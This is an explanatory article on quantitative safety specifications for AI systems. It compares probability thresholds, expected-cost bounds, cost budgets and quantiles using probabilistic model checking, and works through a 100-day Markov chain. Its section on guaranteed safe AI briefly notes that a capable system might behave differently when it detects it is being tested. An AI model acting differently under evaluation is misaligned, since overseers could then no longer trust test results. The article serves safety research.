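# Four ways to bound harm within a time horizon: probability thresholds, expected cost, cost budgets and quantiles

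## World models, harm states and horizons

A safety specification for an AI system states precisely which outcomes people are willing to accept from it. When outcomes depend partly on chance, the specification must include a numerical limit, such as a maximum probability of disaster or a maximum average amount of damage over a stated period. Engineers in older industries already set such limits. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, point to safety integrity levels, which specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure and underlie various technical standards for safety-critical systems.

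A numerical bound on harm can limit a probability, an average, the chance of an event measured against a budget, or a quantile, and these limits differ in meaning. Comparing them requires a few definitions, nearly all from probabilistic model checking, a branch of computer science that builds mathematical models of systems with random behaviour and computes probabilities and averages from them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

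Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of approaches for giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. Each approach has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world. The safety specification describes, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that produces a checkable guarantee, ideally a proof, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover other road users, the weather and the car's own parts, and the specification would contain driving rules and limits on the chance of a collision.

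The proposal is a response to the weakness of testing. Testers can search for months and still miss a serious failure, and a capable system might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

In the formal version of the definition, a specification is a function $\psi$ that takes a policy $\pi$ (the rule by which the system acts) and a world model $m$, and returns a value $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates this value, and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result lies in "some permissible set", which the definition does not specify. If $\psi$ is the probability of getting through a year without a catastrophe, for example, someone still has to decide whether to require 0.999 or 0.999999, and that decision can't be derived mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after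 collective deliberation. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, likewise treats acceptable risk levels as a choice that the people affected should inform.

Dalrymple and colleagues restrict values to between 0 and 1 so that a system can satisfy its specification completely and then has no reason to keep optimising for more. An average amount of harm, in lives or money, is not limited to that range, so it fits the scheme only after rescaling or as a yes-or-no comparison with a limit.

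*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) raised the prospect of assurances for AI like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but judged that the methods available at the time could not support strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. The definitions below specify what a guarantee would mean if someone had a world model good enough to compute one.

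### Chains, decision processes and policies

The simplest world model used here is a discrete-time Markov chain. It has a set of states, a starting state and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. That distribution depends only on the current state. A run is one complete sequence of states. The probability that a run begins with a given sequence of states is the product of the transition probabilities along that sequence. In an example from Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a sequence whose three transitions have probabilities 1, 0.3 and 0.5 has probability 0.15. These products determine the probabilities of larger sets of runs, such as all those that reach a given state within 100 steps.

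A Markov decision process adds actions to a Markov chain. Each state has one or more available actions, and each action has its own distribution over next states. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes a Markov chain as a decision process with one choice per state. A policy, which model-checking papers also call a scheduler, a strategy or an adversary, is a rule that picks the action. Its choice may depend on the whole history of the run so far and, in the most general definition, may also be random. A decision process and a policy together give a Markov chain, so runs have probabilities only once a policy is fixed. Without a policy, there is no single probability of catastrophe for a specification to limit.

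By convention, model checkers treat a bound on a decision process as holding only if it holds for every policy left open. To check an upper limit on a probability, they therefore compute the maximum over all those policies. Forejt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that can attempt a task in two ways. The safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise sends the system back to the start. The risky procedure succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails completely. The highest probability of ever failing under any policy is 0.5, but a policy that always picks the safe procedure never fails. A limit of 0.1 on the probability of failure therefore holds if the system is restricted to the safe policy but not if the choice is left open, so anyone relying on a certificate has to know which choices it leaves open.

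Open choices can represent more than the AI system's decisions. Forejt and colleagues also use them for an environment whose behaviour is unknown, components that run in parallel in an unpredictable order, and parts of the system too complex to model in detail. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way. The world model then gives a set of things people might do, without probabilities, and the verifier has to check the specification against each one.

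A designer searching for a good controller asks the weaker question of whether some policy meets the bound. *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* (Ummels and Baier, 2013) treats both versions of the question equally. For a finished AI system, it seems sensible to combine them by fixing the system's own policy and requiring the bound to hold whatever other people and the environment might do.

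### Counting harm up to a horizon

A harm state is a state of the world model that is marked as unacceptable in the specification. Catastrophes are usually absorbing states, which the system never leaves once it enters them.

The horizon $T$ is the number of steps over which the specification counts harm. If a world model has the same small chance of catastrophe every day, catastrophe becomes certain in the long run, so without a horizon no probability threshold below 1 could hold.

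Some harms are smaller and can happen repeatedly, so the model also needs costs. A cost is a non-negative number that measures the harm done at one step. The software tends to use a more cheerful word: PRISM's *Costs and rewards*, a page in the manual of a widely used model checker, explains that the tool follows older literature in calling these numbers rewards even when they stand for something to minimise. Adding the costs along a run gives the accumulated harm

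$$L = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_T,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost incurred at step $t$. $L$ is a random variable. Each run has one value of $L$, and the probabilities of the runs determine how likely each value is. The function $F(x) = P(L \le x)$, the cumulative distribution function, holds all of this information. In a decision process there is one such distribution for every policy.

To include both a catastrophe and minor accidents in the cost $L$, someone must decide how many minor accidents are as bad as the catastrophe. Harm states don't require this judgement, because they only mark the catastrophe as unacceptable.

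### A chain for 100 days

The calculations in later sections use one small chain. A system operates for up to 100 days and each day is one step, so $T = 100$. On any day that begins with the system still operating, one of three things happens.

| Event | Probability | Cost | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0.98999 | 0 | Operating |
| Minor incident | 0.01 | 1 | Operating |
| Catastrophe | 0.00001 | 10,000 | Catastrophe, permanently |

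The cost of 10,000 applies once, on entry to the catastrophe state, and staying there adds no further cost. Catastrophe is the only harm state, although a minor incident also has a cost. The model has no actions because the policy and every other open choice are already fixed. The figures are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for any real system.

The distribution of $L$ follows directly. The probability of $k$ minor incidents and no catastrophe is

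$$\binom{100}{k}\,0.01^{k}\;0.98999^{\,100-k}.$$

This gives a probability of about 0.366 for a run with no harm. For runs with minor incidents but no catastrophe, it gives 0.369 for one incident, 0.185 for two and 0.079 for three or more. The remaining runs, about one in a thousand, contain the catastrophe. The values of $L$ therefore fall into two widely separated groups. $L$ lies between 0 and 100 in runs without a catastrophe, nearly always close to 0, and between 10,000 and 10,099 in runs with one.

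Rebuilding the chain in a model checker takes care, because the cost of a catastrophe must be counted "once, on entry". The standard formula in Forejt and colleagues adds up the costs of the states occupied at the start of each step. If the modeller attaches 10,000 to the catastrophe state, a catastrophe on day 1 adds 990,000 to the total, because the system is in that state at the start of 99 further steps, while a catastrophe on day 100 adds nothing. PRISM's transition rewards can't fix this by themselves, since they depend on the state a transition leaves and on its action label, and all three events share both. One remedy is to add two states, one for a day with a minor incident (cost 1) and one for the moment of catastrophe (cost 10,000), with the second leading straight into a permanent state with no cost. The sum must then run for 101 steps to include the events of day 100.

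A more serious concern is that the world model itself may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how this weakens a guarantee for a specification with a finite horizon. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, then a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model satisfies it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ over $n$ steps. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 would be extraordinarily low for a model of anything involving people, yet over 100 daily steps it reduces the guarantee to about 0.990. That leaves a probability of up to about 1% that the policy violates the specification, which is ten times the chain's total probability of catastrophe.

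Small errors in the transition probabilities can do similar damage. Volk and colleagues modelled a cooperative children's board game that players win with probability 0.63 if they play optimally. When they let the probability of each face of the die vary by up to 1/36, the best achievable chance of winning ranged from 0.43 to 0.80. They note that this variation affected the chance of winning much more than the players' strategy did. Any form of bound on harm is sensitive to such errors in the same way.

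### Four summaries of one distribution

*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) splits a quantitative property into a random variable that assigns a value to each run and an aggregation function that reduces the variable to one number. This split helps show how the four formulations are related.

A probability threshold requires the probability of reaching a harm state within the horizon to be at most $p$. An expected-cost bound, expressed in model checkers with a reward operator, limits the average of $L$ over all runs. Cost-bounded reachability concerns the probability of reaching a chosen state before the accumulated cost exceeds a budget $B$. A quantile bound fixes a probability $\tau$ and limits the smallest budget $B$ for which $P(L \le B) \ge \tau$.

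In the 100-day chain, all four bounds can be computed from the distribution of $L$. A run contains the catastrophe exactly when $L$ is at least 10,000, so the probability threshold limits $P(L \ge 10{,}000)$. The expected cost is the sum of all values of $L$, each weighted by its probability. If the chosen state in cost-bounded reachability is "day 100 is over", the probability of reaching it within budget $B$ is $P(L \le B)$, the cumulative distribution function at $B$. The quantile inverts this function, starting from a probability and finding the corresponding budget.

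Other world models may allow a hundred minor incidents to cost as much as one catastrophe, in which case the modeller could not tell from $L$ whether a catastrophe had happened. The modeller can then keep a second tally that assigns a cost of 1 to the first entry into a harm state and 0 to everything else. The expected value of this tally is exactly the probability of reaching a harm state.

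## Bounding the probability of reaching a harm state

Computer scientists usually write a probability threshold in PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), a language for stating properties of random systems that Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994:

$$P_{\le p}\,[\,F^{\le T}\,\text{harm}\,].$$

### Reading the formula

The inner part, $F^{\le T}\,\text{harm}$, is true of a single run if the starting state or any of the next $T$ states is labeled "harm". The outer part, $P_{\le p}$, requires the total probability of all such runs to be at most $p$. In a decision process, this must hold under every policy that has not been ruled out.

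For the 100-day chain and a threshold of one in a thousand, a PRISM user would type `P<=0.001 [ F<=100 "catastrophe" ]`. PRISM's manual page *The P operator* also describes the query `Pmax=?`, which returns the highest probability under any policy instead of a yes or no. This number is usually useful because it shows how close the system comes to the limit.

PCTL can also express the designer's weaker question of whether some policy keeps the probability of reaching harm within $T$ steps at or below $p$. The formula $P_{>p}[F^{\le T}\,\text{harm}]$ is true exactly when the probability exceeds $p$ under every policy, so its negation, $\neg P_{>p}[F^{\le T}\,\text{harm}]$, is true exactly when some policy meets the bound. Forejt and colleagues describe this translation.

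In PCTL, $F$ is a special case of the "until" operator, which can also restrict what happens before harm occurs. For example, the formula $P_{\le p}[\neg\text{shutdown}\;U^{\le T}\,\text{harm}]$ limits the probability that harm occurs within $T$ steps and before anyone shuts the system down.

### Computing the probability

Let $x_\ell(s)$ be the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching a harm state from state $s$ within $\ell$ steps. It equals 1 if $s$ is itself a harm state. If $s$ is not a harm state and no steps remain, it equals 0. Otherwise

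$$x_\ell(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; x_{\ell-1}(s').$$

The calculation works backwards from the horizon. It starts with no steps left, where the answer is obvious, and uses the values for $\ell-1$ steps to compute those for $\ell$. After $T$ passes over the model, we compare $x_T$ at the starting state with $p$.

In the 100-day chain there are no choices, so the maximum drops out, and only the operating state needs any work. From there the system enters catastrophe with probability 0.00001 and otherwise carries on operating, with or without a minor incident:

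$$x_\ell = 0.00001 + 0.99999\,x_{\ell-1}, \qquad x_0 = 0.$$

The first values are $x_1 = 0.00001$ and $x_2 = 0.0000199999$. In general $x_\ell = 1 - 0.99999^{\ell}$, so $x_{100} \approx 0.0009995$. The chain narrowly meets a threshold of 0.001. Raising the daily probability of catastrophe from 0.00001 to 0.00001001 would push $x_{100}$ above the threshold.

When several actions are available, the worst one can depend on how many steps are left. Suppose one action causes a catastrophe at the next step with probability 0.1, and another causes one with probability 0.2 but takes two steps. The first action is worse with one step left, and the second is worse with two or more. The recursion accounts for this because it takes the maximum over actions separately for each number of remaining steps.

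A finite horizon also avoids the need to decide when to stop iterating. Without one, model checkers often repeat the same update until the values barely change, and Forejt and colleagues warn that this stopping rule does not guarantee an accurate answer. In their example, with a tolerance of 0.001, the iteration stops at 0.74849 when the true value is 0.75.

Rare catastrophes can make the error far worse. Suppose the system in the 100-day chain could also retire safely each day, with probability 0.00001, and ran with no time limit. It would be equally likely to end in catastrophe or in retirement, so the true probability of catastrophe is 0.5. The first update moves the estimate from 0 to 0.00001, a change well inside the tolerance, so the iteration stops with that estimate. Forejt and colleagues suggest testing the relative change when probabilities are very small, which would at least keep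 this calculation going.

### Harm relative to doing nothing

A plain threshold runs into trouble once the world model contains a whole population. Over 100 days some people will come to harm whatever an AI system does, so the probability that "someone is harmed" is close to 1 and no useful limit on it could hold. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), the founding document of the programme that Ammann now directs, gets round this by comparing the AI system with one that does nothing. Its example of a specification is, in slightly tidied notation,

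$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\Omega}\Big[\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}_v\big(\text{AIController},\omega\big)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{Harmed}_v\big(\text{DoNothing},\omega\big)\Big] < 10^{-4}.$$

Here $\omega$ fixes everything uncertain about the world, such as the weather. For each $\omega$, the world model produces one history in which the AI controller acts and one in which it does nothing. The statement in brackets is true if at least one person $v$ comes to harm in the first history but not in the second. Averaging over $\omega$, with true counted as 1 and false as 0, gives the probability that the statement is true, which the specification requires to be below one in ten thousand.

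The formula has no explicit time horizon, so the horizon must come from the world model or the definition of harm. Version 1.1 of the 2024 thesis does call for policies with finite-horizon guarantees. Ammann kept the comparison in the May 2026 successor, which gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing.

This comparison needs more information than a Markov chain contains. Suppose a person has a 0.001 probability of coming to harm if the AI system acts, and the same probability if it does nothing. If the same chance events cause the harm in both cases, the AI system's action makes no difference, and the probability in ARIA's formula is 0. If the events that cause harm when the system acts would not cause harm when it does nothing, the probability is 0.001, ten times the limit. Two separate Markov chains, one for each case, can't distinguish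 these possibilities. The shared $\omega$ does distinguish them, so ARIA expected counterfactual queries to need an extended specification language.

The test is strict in requiring that the same person be unharmed in the second history. A traffic-control system that halved road deaths but changed who died would almost certainly fail it.

It can also be very lenient. If an AI system already runs an electricity grid, doing nothing may cause a blackout that harms thousands of people, and harm to any of them would then not count against the system. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) makes the default action explicit and warns against assuming that it is always to do nothing, but gives no general method for choosing one. For the grid, control by the existing human operators seems a more sensible default.

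A further difficulty arises when a harm has more than one sufficient cause. ARIA's formula is a "but-for" test, under which an AI system harms someone only if that person would have escaped harm without it. If two AI systems would each cause the same blackout by themselves, switching off either one leaves everybody harmed by the other, so neither counts as causing the harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) contrasts its definition with accounts that, like this test, consider only but-for causation.

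### Binary harm, one action at a time

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, also represent harm as a binary variable $H$, which equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. They leave the definition of harm to others. In the simplest case, where each state records whether harm has occurred, the probability that $H = 1$ is the probability of reaching a harmful state after the action being considered. A guardrail would block any action whose probability of harm might exceed a threshold.

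Nobody knows which world model is correct, so the guardrail keeps many candidate models, called theories, and updates the plausibility of each as data arrive. To judge an action, it finds the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted probability of harm, and uses that theory's prediction. Suppose one theory has plausibility 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.001, while another has plausibility 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.2. The products are 0.0009 and 0.02, so the guardrail uses 0.2. With a threshold of 0.05, it blocks the action, whereas a plausibility-weighted average of about 0.02 would have let it through.

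Bengio and colleagues prove that, given enough independent observations, the cautious prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and has a non-zero starting plausibility. The result doesn't specify how many observations are enough, so an operator can't use it alone to decide when to start trusting the guardrail.

A threshold per action is very different from a threshold per horizon. If each action has a probability of harm of at most $q$, given what has happened so far, then the probability of harm over $n$ actions is at most $1-(1-q)^n$, which is close to $nq$ when $nq$ is small. An agent that acts once a second takes 8.64 million actions in 100 days. To keep the probability of harm over that period within 0.001 by this bound, it would need a threshold of roughly one in ten billion per action.

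### Finding a policy that meets the threshold

Synthesis, the designer's task of finding a policy that meets the threshold, is fairly easy for plain thresholds. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, note that linear programming solves it in polynomial time, even when several harm labels each have their own threshold. To include a horizon $T$, the designer can add a step counter to the state and treat a state as harmful only while the counter is at most $T$.

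Specifications that nest one probability inside another are harder to handle. One might require that, with probability at least 0.99, the system always stays in states from which it would avoid catastrophe with probability at least 0.999. This limits exposure to dangerous situations as well as actual catastrophes. But for PCTL in general, nobody knows whether an algorithm can always find a suitable policy when policies may use memory and randomness. Ohlmann and colleagues report that no such algorithm can exist for one extension of the logic, which has operators limited to a finite window of steps. They define a smaller language, CPCTL, that still allows nesting, and give an algorithm that finds a safe policy whenever some policy could meet slightly stricter thresholds.

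*SC2*, a 2026 sequel by Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, covers agents that learn by trial and error and must be safe both during and after training. Their method gives each state a minimum probability of staying safe. At every step the agent may set different minimums for different next states, but their average, weighted by how likely each state is, must be at least the current minimum. An agent with a minimum of 0.999 could set 0.9995 for one next state and 0.9985 for another if the two are equally likely. A filter, called a shield, blocks any way of choosing actions that would violate the current minimum. The check uses the transition probabilities, so the guarantee depends on their accuracy. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) likewise admits a policy only if the Markov chain it produces satisfies a PCTL formula.

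Work on language models is at an earlier stage. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) and *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) apply PCTL to the text that models generate. For agents, *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov chain from records of an agent's behaviour. The probability computed from this chain is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, with a chosen level of confidence. For catastrophes $\varepsilon$ would have to be tiny, since an estimate that may be off by 0.01 can't show that a probability is below 0.0001. The chain's states also come from the recorded behaviour, so it has no state for a kind of catastrophe that has never occurred. Among the studies it included, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no other that addressed probabilistic safety, and none that applied PRISM-style PCTL checking to the plans of language-model agents.

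### What the threshold ignores

The formula depends only on whether a run reaches the label in time. Suppose the label covers any event that kills at least ten people. A system with a 0.001 probability of killing ten people and a system with a 0.001 probability of killing ten million both meet a threshold of 0.001. A specification can separate them by adding a second label, with a much lower threshold, for much larger disasters. Adding a label and threshold for every level of severity would limit the whole exceedance curve.

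The probability of reaching a harm state also doesn't reflect how often harm occurs. In the 100-day chain, minor incidents made no difference to the recursion. Raising their daily probability from 0.01 to 0.5, and lowering that of harmless days to match, would leave the answer at 0.0010. Moving the harm label to minor incidents doesn't really fix this. At the original daily probability of 0.01, the probability of at least one incident is about 0.63, but a run with one incident counts the same as a run with forty. A modeller who cares about the number of incidents has to build a counter into the state and label, say, the third incident as the harm. ARIA's formula also doesn't distinguish one victim from a million, because either satisfies "someone".

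Nothing after step $T$ counts either, so a policy can meet the bound by delaying harm past the horizon. Even when a policy doesn't do this, a short horizon can make a persistent risk look small. If the system in the chain kept running under the same daily probabilities for a hundred years, it would pass every new 100-day check at a threshold of 0.001 until a catastrophe occurred, yet the probability of a catastrophe during that century would be about 31%.

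### Many copies of one system

Developers can run many copies of an AI system at once, and a threshold for one copy says little about all of them together. If each of $N$ copies has probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe within the horizon, and the copies are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.0001$, the limit in ARIA's example, the probability for a group of 1,000 copies is about 9.5%. To bring the group's probability down to 0.0001, each copy would need a threshold of about one in ten million.

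Independence is a doubtful assumption for copies of one model. They share the same weights and therefore the same flaws, and one software update or widely shared malicious input could affect all of them on the same day. The probability of at least one catastrophe is 0.0001 if all 1,000 copies always fail together, and 0.1 if no two ever fail in the same run. Every other pattern of dependence gives a probability between these, provided that 0.0001 is the correct probability for each copy when the others are running too.

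So shared flaws make "at least one catastrophe" less likely, but mostly because the formula treats one failure and many failures the same. The expected number of failing copies is 0.1 in every case. If the copies are independent, the probability that five or more fail is below one in ten million, whereas if they are perfectly dependent, the probability that all 1,000 fail together is one in ten thousand. A mixture is probably more realistic. If half of each copy's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from independent causes, the probability of at least one failure is about 4.9%, and the probability that every copy fails is still 0.00005.

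Copies can also make one another more dangerous, for example by reacting to the same market signal and amplifying it. A value of $p$ computed for a single copy in an otherwise unchanged world is then too low, and even $Np$ may underestimate the risk. ARIA's comparison does not solve this if each copy has its own certificate, because "doing nothing" then means switching off one copy and leaving the other 999 running. The harm might well happen anyway, so no single copy would be responsible under the but-for test. To detect such harm, the world model has to contain all the copies, and "doing nothing" has to mean switching them all off together.

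## Bounding the expected amount of harm

In the example of the 1,000 copies, the expected number of failures was 0.1 under every pattern of dependence, because expected values add regardless of dependence, while probabilities generally don't. An expected-cost bound uses this property by limiting the average accumulated harm $L$ over all runs. Unlike a probability threshold, it takes into account how severe each harm is and how often it occurs.

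### The reward operator

Model checkers write the bound with a reward operator, $R$:

$$R_{\le b}\,[\,C^{\le T}\,].$$

The inner part, $C^{\le T}$, is the total cost of a run's first $T$ steps. The outer part requires the average of that total to be at most $b$ under every policy still allowed. In PRISM, `R<=11 [ C<=100 ]` tests a limit of 11 over 100 steps, and `Rmax=? [ C<=100 ]` returns the highest average under any policy. PRISM's manual page for the operator, *Reward-based properties*, cites *Stochastic Model Checking* by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2007) for the exact definitions on Markov chains.

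Let $y_\ell(s)$ be the highest expected cost over the next $\ell$ steps from state $s$, and let $c(s,a)$ be the expected cost of one step when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. With no steps left, $y_0(s) = 0$. Otherwise

$$y_\ell(s) = \max_a \Big[\, c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; y_{\ell-1}(s') \Big].$$

This closely resembles the recursion for the probability of harm, except that harm now enters as an amount added at each step.

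In the 100-day chain, an operating day has an expected cost of $0.01 \times 1 + 0.00001 \times 10{,}000 = 0.11$. The system is still operating the next day with probability 0.99999, so

$$y_\ell = 0.11 + 0.99999\,y_{\ell-1}, \qquad y_0 = 0.$$

The first values are $y_1 = 0.11$ and $y_2 \approx 0.22$, and after 100 passes $y_{100} \approx 10.99$. This is 0.11 times the expected number of days that begin with the system operating, which is 99.95. Minor incidents contribute about 1.0 and the catastrophe about 10.0, so 91% of the expected harm comes from an event that happens in one run in a thousand.

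The expected total depends only on the average cost of each step, so the modeller can attach a cost of 0.11 to the operating state and sum over 100 steps, without the two extra states needed to represent the costs correctly in PRISM. Using this average would give wrong results for budgets or quantiles, which depend on the actual amounts.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error, use the same bound under another name. A constrained Markov decision process has a reward $r_t$ for doing the task and a separate cost $c_t$ for doing harm, and the agent has to solve

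$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses the framework from a 1999 book by Altman to compare seven ways of writing the safety constraint. It describes limiting the expected total cost as one of the most popular, partly because the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward, which here means something desirable. For a fixed number $\lambda$, an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise $r_t - \lambda c_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward and $c_t$ is the cost.

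Lagrangian methods adjust $\lambda$ during training, raising it while the average cost is above $d$ and lowering it, though never below zero, while the average is below $d$. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that this adjustment depends only on the gap between the average and $d$. Two policies with the same average cost get the same penalty, even if one causes a little harm in every run and the other causes a lot of harm in a few.

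If the world model is known and small enough, a designer doesn't need trial and error. Let $x_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the system is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The expected reward is the sum of $x_t(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all steps, states and actions, and the expected cost is the same sum with $c$ in place of $r$. The probability of being in a state must also equal the probability of arriving there from the previous step. All these expressions are linear in $x$, so a linear program can find the best policy, which may have to choose some actions at random. A designer who wants separate budgets for different harms, such as injuries and property damage, adds one linear constraint for each.

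### Three formulas that give the wrong number

An obvious PRISM query for expected harm is `R=? [ F "catastrophe" ]`, which gives the expected cost until a catastrophe. PRISM returns infinity unless the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. The PRISM documentation describes this as its developers' choice. A run that never reaches its target often accumulates cost forever, for example when the cost represents time.

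The rule makes sense for "expected time until the job is finished", but it has a perverse effect when the target is a catastrophe. In a decision process, the highest expected cost is finite only if every policy reaches the target with probability 1. The bound `R<=11 [ F "catastrophe" ]` can therefore be satisfied only by systems that are certain to cause a catastrophe, and even a system that always avoids one fails it.

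Even a finite answer can omit most of the harm, because PRISM leaves out the cost of the target state. In the version of the chain with separate states for a minor incident and the moment of catastrophe, catastrophe is certain if there is no time limit. On average, the system operates for 100,000 days and has 1,000 minor incidents before then. The query returns 1,000. PRISM's query for the total cost, `R=? [ C ]`, returns 11,000 for the same model because it includes the 10,000 for the catastrophe.

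The cumulative form `C<=T` avoids both problems. If the modeller uses `F` instead, the target has to be something every run reaches, such as "100 days have passed or the system has stopped for good", and the cost of the catastrophe has to be assigned to a state that comes before the target.

Discounting is the third way to go wrong. PRISM 4.11, released in October 2026, added discounted rewards for Markov chains and Markov decision processes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the tool multiplies a cost at step $i$ by $0.9^i$, counting from 0. A catastrophe with a cost of 10,000 at step 50 therefore counts as about 52.

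For the whole 100-day chain, with 0.11 attached to the operating state, the query `R=? [ C{discount=0.9}<=100 ]` returns 1.10 instead of 10.99. Discounting by 0.9 gives the same answer as assuming that the system has a 10% chance of shutting down harmlessly after each day. Such a system would operate for about ten days on average, and ten days at 0.11 come to 1.10. Discounting is reasonable for money, which can earn interest, but it's hard to see why a death on day 50 should count only a two-hundredth as much as a death today.

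Reinforcement learning often discounts future costs by default. The standard constraint in the survey by Wachi and colleagues has a discount factor below 1, and *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a newer training method, also defines its limits on discounted cost. Tetteh and Fleming trained one of their agents with a factor of 0.99 on tasks of up to 1,000 steps. With that factor, a cost 500 steps ahead counts for only 0.7% of its size at the first step, but almost in full once the agent gets close to it. They measured the finished policies by undiscounted totals, which seems right for a safety claim however the agent was trained.

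Correcting a constraint for discounting can make it much stricter. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an expected-cost constraint to keep the probability of entering an unsafe state below a limit $\delta$. Without discounting, the constraint guarantees that limit. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the paper's correction amounts to multiplying the budget by $\gamma^T$, the weight of the last step. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $T = 100$, this divides the budget by about 38,000.

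### Severity, additivity and computing time

An expected-cost bound can distinguish the system with a 0.001 probability of killing ten people from the one with the same probability of killing ten million. If the cost is the number of deaths, their expected costs are 0.01 and 10,000. Expected cost also depends on how often harm occurs. In the chain, raising the daily probability of a minor incident from 0.01 to 0.5 increases the expected cost from 10.99 to 59.97.

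Expected harm is also additive. For any $N$ systems with accumulated harms $L_1, \dots, L_N$,

$$\mathbb{E}[L_1 + \dots + L_N] = \mathbb{E}[L_1] + \dots + \mathbb{E}[L_N],$$

whether the systems are independent, share every flaw or never fail in the same run. A thousand copies of the 100-day chain have a total expected cost of about 10,995 in all three cases. A regulator could therefore set a limit for a whole industry, divide it among developers and check each developer separately. Probability thresholds can be divided up in the same way, but their sum gives only an upper limit on the probability of at least one failure.

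As with probabilities, the figure for each system has to be correct when the others are running too. The total harm also has to equal the sum of the individual harms. If a thousand simultaneous power cuts do more damage than a thousand separate ones, because hospitals have nowhere to send their patients, the model has to count the extra damage as an additional harm.

Additivity also has a drawback for catastrophes, because the expected total doesn't reflect whether they tend to happen together. For the thousand copies, an expected-cost bound treats two risks as equally acceptable: about one catastrophe per 100 days, and a one-in-a-thousand chance over the same period of a thousand catastrophes at once.

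The third advantage is that expected harm takes less time to compute. Each pass of the recursion uses every transition in the model once, and there are $T$ passes. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) describes minimising the expected total cost as a classical problem that linear programming solves in polynomial time. It also proves that questions about the probability of staying within a budget are much harder, even for Markov chains without loops.

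Those results assume a world model with known probabilities. Without one, developers have to estimate the average from test runs, and rare catastrophes make such estimates unreliable. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 simulated runs of the chain contain no catastrophe. In that case, the estimate would be close to 1.0, a tenth of the true value. A single catastrophe would raise it to about 11. Reducing the standard error to 1 would take roughly 100,000 runs.

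### What the bound allows in a single run

The 100-day chain has an average cost of 10.99, so it meets a limit of 11 on expected cost. But almost no run has a cost near that average. $L$ is 0, 1 or 2 in 92% of runs and at least 10,000 in 0.1%.

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, state the problem as a formula for language-model agents that use tools over many steps. If a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of outcomes has a very high cost $C_{\text{tail}}$ and the rest cost almost nothing, then

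$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx \varepsilon \cdot C_{\text{tail}},$$

which can be small even when $C_{\text{tail}}$ is enormous. For the catastrophe in the chain, the product is $0.001 \times 10{,}000 = 10$.

The formula also counts partly in the bound's favor, because for a fixed limit, a larger $C_{\text{tail}}$ requires a smaller $\varepsilon$. By Markov's inequality, a limit of 11 keeps the probability of a 10,000-point catastrophe to at most 0.0011. The objection is therefore strongest when the cost numbers understate how bad the worst outcomes are, or when people care about those outcomes more than in proportion to their cost.

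Tetteh and Fleming measured how far apart the average and the worst runs can be. They trained agents with five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of test environments that assign costs to safety violations. The budget was an average cost of 25 per episode, and they ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. On one task, policies trained with an algorithm called CPO met the budget with an average cost of 19, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139 and accounted for nearly three quarters of the total cost.

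The other four algorithms had average costs of 47 to 55 on the same task, so they exceeded even the limit on the average. CPO met that limit but had a task score of only 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the others. Including a constraint in the training objective evidently doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will satisfy it. The results come from only three or four training runs per algorithm on this task, and from tasks where violations are common. They show that the gap between average and worst runs can be large, but they are weak evidence of how often a real system would cause a catastrophe.

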